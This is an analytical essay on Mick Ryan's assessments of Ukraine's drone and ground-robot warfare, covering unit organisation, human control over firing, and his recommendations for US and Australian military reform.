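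To repeat such an attack, an army needs more than one inventive platoon. In *Adaptation War*, Ryan notes that Ukraine's military expected in 2025 to form a ground robot company in each brigade. A company can have its own mechanics, trainers and commander, and brigade staff can include it in their plans from the start.

### Ryan's doubts about robots in combat

In the CSIS paper, eleven months after Lyptsi, Ryan was noticeably less enthusiastic about ground robots. He reports that they had been less successful in combat units than hoped, except in carrying supplies forward and bringing back the wounded. He bases this on what some of the people he met in Ukraine told him, so the finding is fairly tentative. He has firmer evidence that brigades had kept their three to five infantry battalions, even with one or two drone battalions.

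Ryan concluded that drones extend what soldiers can do but do not replace them. Ukraine seemed to have a more ambitious goal. A few months earlier, in *Adaptation War*, he had described its overall vision as eventually replacing humans with autonomous systems in the fight against Russia.

In October 2025, Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, gave a more favourable account of robots in combat. According to Defense One (2025), he wrote that Ukrainian forces had come to regard weapons on ground robots as the ideal way to support an assault on isolated Russian troops. He also found robots useful for bringing building materials to newly captured positions. The two accounts can both be right, because Watling described the method that Ukrainian forces preferred, while Ryan reported how far ordinary combat units had managed to make robots work.

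### What 2026 added

Ground robot missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most involved delivering supplies or evacuating casualties. A Lowy Institute article cites a colonel who says ground robots handle 70% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's front-line logistics. It also quotes an officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five, so the mission count may include many failures.

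Combat use also became more organised. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robot work began as a platoon in one assault battalion and grew into NC13, a separate unit that only attacks and defends. Another unit, NOVA, handles supply and evacuation. NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, describes the change in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026). In nine months, NC13 carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations and 103 sabotage missions. That is a substantial record for a new kind of unit, but it is less than 0.2% of the missions Ukraine's ground robots carried out in a comparable period.

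NC13 also claims to have saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych says this is the number of people the robots replaced, reasoning that attacking one dugout might otherwise take up to eight soldiers. Many of those soldiers would presumably have survived, so the number is better read as a count of dangerous jobs soldiers avoided.

On 13 April 2026 Zelenskyy announced that, for the first time in the war, ground robots and drones had taken an enemy position without infantry or Ukrainian losses. He did not name the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* suggests Lyptsi, but Zelenskyy said the defenders had surrendered, and the accounts from the brigade at Lyptsi mention no prisoners. An attack in the Kharkiv region that the 3rd Assault Brigade announced in July 2025 fits better. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*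 quotes the brigade's claim of "No infantry, no casualties". That attack happened before Ryan wrote his CSIS paper, so if Zelenskyy meant this attack, his announcement does not show that robots improved after the paper.

Holding ground is a harder test for robots than taking it. The best evidence against Ryan's view is that in 2025 NC13's crews held one position for 45 days with a single armed robot and no soldiers present. But the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, so crews serviced it more than 20 times. It also depended on reconnaissance drones flown by others to find approaching Russians. Holding one position this way doesn't show that robots could hold a front.

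The Third Army Corps, to which NC13 belongs, planned to replace about 30% of its infantry with robots by the end of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. Yet its offensive that autumn, Operation Vivaldi, which recaptured 176 square kilometres and took at least 250 prisoners, still used infantry. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes robots breaking into Russian defences to clear the way for soldiers.

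An attack near Lyman in November went worse. Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) thinks the failure will matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. The details may be unreliable because they came from Russian sources (Defense Express, *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Still, the report suggests that Ukraine no longer has the advantage of surprise that Khartiia had in 2024.

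These results make Ryan's remark about disappointing combat robots look dated, at least for the best units. His larger claim holds up better, though "extend" and "replace" can describe the same change. If one soldier with robots can do work that used to take three, the robots have extended one soldier and replaced two. That already seems to be happening. In some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, according to Katie Livingstone's Defense News article, which UNDEF's *No tenemos infantería* reproduces. Ukraine can manage with fewer infantry, though nobody has shown that it can manage without any. It is using machines partly out of necessity, since Livingstone also describes an army short of about 300,000 people.

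Ryan does not seem to have changed his mind. He opened *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026), published that October, with the Cipher Brief article's line that infantry wins wars and robots go first to protect it. He also recalled predicting, in his 2018 report on soldiers and machines working together, that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century, a number Ukraine is reaching about 25 years early.

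### Who decides to fire

In the operations that Ukrainian units have described in most detail, people decided when to fire. At Lyptsi, each drone had a pilot. During the 45-day defence, drone pilots reported Russian movements, and the operator then moved the robot into place and directed its fire, according to Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War*.

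Software is taking over the tasks around that decision. In November 2026 a National Guard unit showed a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres without anyone steering it, along a route the crew had scanned beforehand. This left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). A Ukrainian company's ground robots now have software that helps operators detect people at longer range. Boyer describes systems that help a drone complete its approach to a target with limited human intervention.

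None of these functions requires a machine to choose whom to attack, but they can change how meaningful the human choice is. An operator who has watched a building for an hour knows more about who is inside than one who has a few seconds to approve a software alert. The difference grows if one person supervises many machines, as Hinote and Ryan expect. Jamming also makes human control harder, because a robot that loses its link must either stop or carry on without its operator.

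Ryan writes in *Adaptation War* that it "remains uncertain" how far armies can retain human oversight as autonomy spreads to ground and sea drones and to swarms, and that they will probably need new ideas about command and organisation. When asked about combining artificial intelligence with drones, the 22-year-old who commanded Khartiia's robot platoon at Lyptsi, call sign "Happy", said he thought it was only a matter of time before a person made a big mistake.

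## What Ryan asks of Western militaries

Ryan's most detailed advice is for the United States. When *Empowering the Edge* came out in February 2024, no American unit had equipped and trained itself with drones on anything like Ukraine's scale. Hinote and Ryan gave several reasons. Some Americans assumed that their forces would fight differently, and the armed forces lacked urgency. Large defence companies saw too little profit in drones to commit fully. Many commanders did not really believe in mission command, whatever they said in public, so they had little incentive to buy equipment that gives junior leaders more freedom. A bigger drone budget would mainly solve the problem of low profits for defence companies.

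### The 2024 recommendations

The temporary task force that Hinote and Ryan proposed would be small and fast, with members from all the armed services, the civil service, science and business. It would work out how to fight with many more machines per person, design new careers and promotion routes, and explore different unit structures. It would work alongside the officials who choose equipment, so that the Pentagon did not buy drones before deciding how to use them.

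In August 2023 Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field several thousand cheap, expendable uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. Hinote and Ryan welcomed it but insisted that the Pentagon tie it to doctrine, organisation and training.

They also wanted the Pentagon to separate the design of drones from their manufacture. It usually looks for one company to do both, which shuts out small firms that have an excellent design but no large factory. Instead, the government would choose the best design and let other companies compete to build it. It could also share the design with allies, whose factories would add to the supply and whose forces would have compatible drones. However, Ryan also describes Ukrainian drones changing every week or two. A government can send new software to every drone at once, but it would struggle to change the hardware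 that often in factories across several countries.

Hinote and Ryan suggested that allies form something like AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Members would link their sensors and command systems, write common doctrine for drones and keep spare manufacturing capacity. They also made a more modest recommendation, probably easier to carry out, that units start training with commercial drones immediately. The experience would carry over even if they fought with different drones.

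### From Replicator to a new command

Replicator soon lost its central place in American policy. In January 2025, days before a change of president, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported doubts about whether it would continue. By September 2026 the Pentagon's signature effort on small drones was the Drone Dominance Program, which picks suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that the program planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet. Hinote and Ryan cite an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, a rate at which 60,000 drones would have lasted about six months.

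The Pentagon also began to reorganise. In July 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). In September the Navy opened a centre in Virginia to work out how to use such systems in battle (Harper (2026), in *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). In October commanders presented Task Force Easy, whose stated aim is "adaptation dominance" in drone technology, a phrase close to Ryan's own terms (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*).

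The largest change, still only a plan, is the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would be under a four-star officer and have some powers like those of a separate service. Hegseth also told the military departments to phase in new career fields for robotics. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". That is very close to Ryan's view, but the resemblance does not show that Ryan influenced the decision.

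A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not act, the leaders wrote, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, which would presumably produce a weaker organisation than the one Hegseth described.

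Project Agincourt resembles the temporary task force of 2024 but has a narrower job. Hinote and Ryan wanted their team to explore several ways of organising forces, whereas Hegseth chose the structure before the team began. The Pentagon intends to combine scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. As in the dispute over Ukraine's and Russia's branches, much depends on whether ordinary units keep their own drones and operators. Hegseth did promise to move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

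In September 2026, however, the Army was about to end an airborne battalion's specialised drone mission, which drew on lessons from Ukraine, and return the battalion to its core infantry role. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to object, according to *Lawmakers with 'deep concerns' press Army leadership* (Harper, 2026). The Army might reasonably want to spread drones across all its infantry instead of keeping them in one special battalion. But if the battalion's experienced people go back to their old work, the Army could lose much of what they learned, and the new command will not be ready to collect it for another year.

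### Choosing leaders who will take risks

Ryan thinks new headquarters will achieve little under cautious leaders. In SCSP's *Adaptation War*, he recommends that the American armed forces assess all candidates for leadership on their tolerance for risk and on how well they encourage subordinates to learn. He also wants service chiefs to define which failures are acceptable, and leaders at every level to say clearly how much risk they will accept so that the people under them can experiment.

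The demand for a definition is the most useful part of this advice. Suppose a lieutenant tries a new tactic in an exercise and loses half the company's drones. The company commander has a good reason to keep quiet unless the army has already said that such losses are acceptable. If it has, the commander can report exactly what went wrong, and other units can learn from it.

Assessing leaders for boldness is harder because a peacetime promotion board sees few decisions with serious consequences, and ambitious officers would soon learn to describe ordinary choices as daring. Ryan wants a better balance between what the historian Andrew Gordon calls "ratcatchers", who innovate, and "regulators", who manage, rather than an army made up entirely of risk-takers.

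He also wants an Indo-Pacific version of NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre, linked to the American commander in the region and to the Pentagon. He wants it because Russia, China, Iran and North Korea increasingly share what they learn, so if one of them discovers a weakness in Western forces, all four may soon know about it. The centre would need what he calls translation mechanisms, ways to work out which lessons from Ukraine apply in the Pacific.

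NATO's centre serves an existing alliance, but the Pacific has only a collection of American alliances and partnerships. Somebody would have to decide which countries could join and how much secret material each could see. Taiwan would be the most awkward case because it has perhaps the most urgent need for Ukraine's lessons, yet Ryan notes elsewhere that it has been unable to join large exercises with foreign partners for many years.

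### Three levels of drone unit for Australia

Ryan is blunter about the Australian Army, in which he served. In his Lowy Institute article, he warns that an Australian force sent into the region could be defeated, as an American brigade was in a training exercise in Germany. He writes that the Australian Army trains with very few drones or counter-drone systems, has no ranges that simulate a constant drone threat, and has no drone units in its battalions, brigades or divisions. He wants soldiers to learn drone and counter-drone skills to the same standard as weapons handling. He also proposes new units at three levels, which correspond fairly closely to Ukraine's.

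| Level | Ryan's proposal | Main jobs | Nearest Ukrainian equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat unit | A drone platoon, eventually a company | Defence, attack, reconnaissance, supply, casualty evacuation | A drone company in each battalion |
| Brigade | A drone unit | Deeper surveillance, attacks on enemy movement and supply, counter-drone work | One or two drone battalions |
| Army | An autonomous warfare brigade, converted from a reserve brigade | Force generation, dealings with industry, learning, long-range strikes | The Unmanned Systems Forces |

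Ukraine's branch could draw on what its brigades had already learned in combat, but Australia would have to create all three levels of this arrangement by order and in peacetime. Its army-level brigade would at first have little Australian practice to collect and would depend on exercises and on what Ukrainians were willing to teach.

Ryan's army-level force would also have less standing than Ukraine's branch. In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre* (2025), he calls the Ukrainian branch the "central nervous system" for drone operations, doctrine and learning. That description is generous because most Ukrainian brigades keep their own drones, but the branch is at least separate from the Ground Forces. An Australian brigade would be part of the Army, where brigades do not normally set standards for one another, so Army headquarters would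 have to give it that authority. The brigade would also have to agree with the Air Force and Navy on who chooses distant targets, which Ukraine had not settled when it launched its branch.

Finally, Ryan proposes spending more on dispersing, hardening and concealing forces, including the bases and supply centres in northern Australia that any Pacific operation would rely on. A drone brigade would be of little help if an enemy could destroy its stores and airfields in the first week. The proposal has become more pressing since Ryan returned to Kyiv in the autumn of 2026. He reports in *Return to Ukraine* (Ryan, 2026) that the people he met there thought Russia held the advantage in strategic strikes.

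### Why a reserve brigade?

The choice of a reserve brigade is surprising because Hinote and Ryan warned in 2024 against handing cultural change to the reserves. They called that change a core mission for every service. The Lowy article would instead make a reserve brigade responsible for helping the whole Army learn.

Much of the conflict disappears once the other two levels are in place. Under Ryan's plan, every combat unit and every brigade would have its own drones, and the Army would test all its soldiers on using them and defending against them, so regular officers could not treat drones as the reserve brigade's responsibility. The 2024 paper also describes the reserves as an opportunity, because reservists often have up-to-date technical skills from civilian work. A reservist who writes software or runs a factory during the week could be better at dealing with drone makers than a career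 infantry officer.

But part-time service is a poor fit for some of the brigade's other jobs. A unit that gathers only for occasional training cannot keep up with Ukraine's changes in software and tactics, let alone teach them to everyone else. Long-range strikes may matter most in the first days of a war, before many reservists have reported for duty. The brigade would also need enough prestige for regular commanders to accept its advice.

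Hinote and Ryan's own model of a workforce that mixes regulars, reservists and contractors would make the two positions compatible. A permanent full-time staff could run training, follow the war in Ukraine and keep the strike units ready, while reservists supplied specialist skills and extra numbers. But if the Army converted the reserve brigade first and put off the platoons and brigade units for lack of money, it would be doing what Hinote and Ryan warned against.

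### Do Ukraine's lessons transfer?

All these proposals assume that other armies can learn from Ukraine's organisation without sharing its circumstances. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a 2025 paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), cautions in its introduction that it is "not axiomatic" that NATO's troops should adopt Ukraine's practices. NATO members are preparing their first wave of troops to retake ground from Russia in 2028, whereas Ukraine in 2025 was preparing its third or fourth wave to wear Russian forces down while defending a wide area.

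Ukraine also relied heavily on drones partly because it was short of soldiers and other weapons and could not count on American aid. RUSI points out that this reliance left Russia with fewer kinds of threat to counter. A NATO army that cut its artillery or infantry to resemble Ukraine's would be copying the results of a shortage, and Ryan insists that infantry remain essential for holding ground.

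In the CSIS paper of November 2025, Ryan himself asked whether combatants could saturate a theatre as scattered as the Pacific with drones, as they have the Ukrainian front, and how quickly. In his paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, he answers that saturation would be harder there but possible in places such as the Taiwan Strait, with large gaps between them. He suggests judging each lesson from Ukraine against four "filters": distance, terrain and weather, politics and culture, and the strength of the likely enemy.

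Distance and terrain alone would change which drones an army needs in the Pacific. Ryan writes that Ukraine makes about 4 million drones a year, of which only around 30,000, or less than 1%, are long-range models. Forces in the Pacific would need a much larger share of long-range drones. Trees hide people from a drone's camera, and natural forest covers 88% of Papua New Guinea, while vegetation covers only about 17% of Ukraine. Heat drains batteries, and heavy rain can damage electronics and weaken signals.

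These findings complicate Ryan's plan for Australia. A drone platoon in the New Guinea jungle would see much less than one in the open fields of Donetsk, so Australia might get more from the army-level brigade's long-range drones than from the platoons that seem worth copying from Ukraine. The 60,000 small drones the Pentagon ordered would also probably be more useful in Europe or on Taiwan than across open ocean. Training against enemy drones is a safer choice, because Ryan expects China to use them in any conflict.

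His reply to people who say Western forces would fight differently also rests mainly on that expectation. In 2024 Hinote and Ryan warned that likely enemies would use drones to inflict unacceptable losses. Even if American generals choose different tactics, they can't control which ones China or Russia uses. In *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026) attacks the same assumption. After living in Kyiv and watching Ukrainians use drones, he concluded that the US Army would struggle in such a fight.

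Curtis Buzzard, who led the American and NATO commands supporting Ukraine and made more than 30 trips there in two years, also thinks the lessons apply well beyond Europe. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, Buzzard (2026) mentions the Indo-Pacific and the defence of the American homeland in particular. He adds that Ukrainians admit their own weaknesses, which is another reason not to copy everything they do.

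Ryan's best answer to the sceptics is his advice to study problems instead of trends. An army anywhere may have to hide from cheap sensors, shoot down drones without spending more than the attacker, and supply troops the enemy can see. Ukraine's solutions may fail in a jungle or at sea, but the problems will still be there. This answer is compatible with RUSI's warning and more persuasive than Ryan's claim that the vast majority of the lessons he has reviewed keep "some level of relevance" in the Pacific, which could be said of almost any lesson.

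Some organisational lessons depend little on how many drones are in use. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026), Noah Sylvia attributes Ukraine's success in digital warfare less to artificial intelligence than to connecting systems and data under strong authority. Britain and NATO could do the same before buying more drones.

The pace of Ukrainian learning will be much harder to reproduce. Ukraine's drone branch can study tens of thousands of strikes a month, and its crews' lives depend on changing what does not work. Ryan acknowledges that armies at peace have less money for adaptation and more bureaucracy, though they also have more time to experiment. Their nearest substitute for the front is an exercise that a brigade can lose, as an American brigade did in Germany, and whose commanders are willing to report why they lost.
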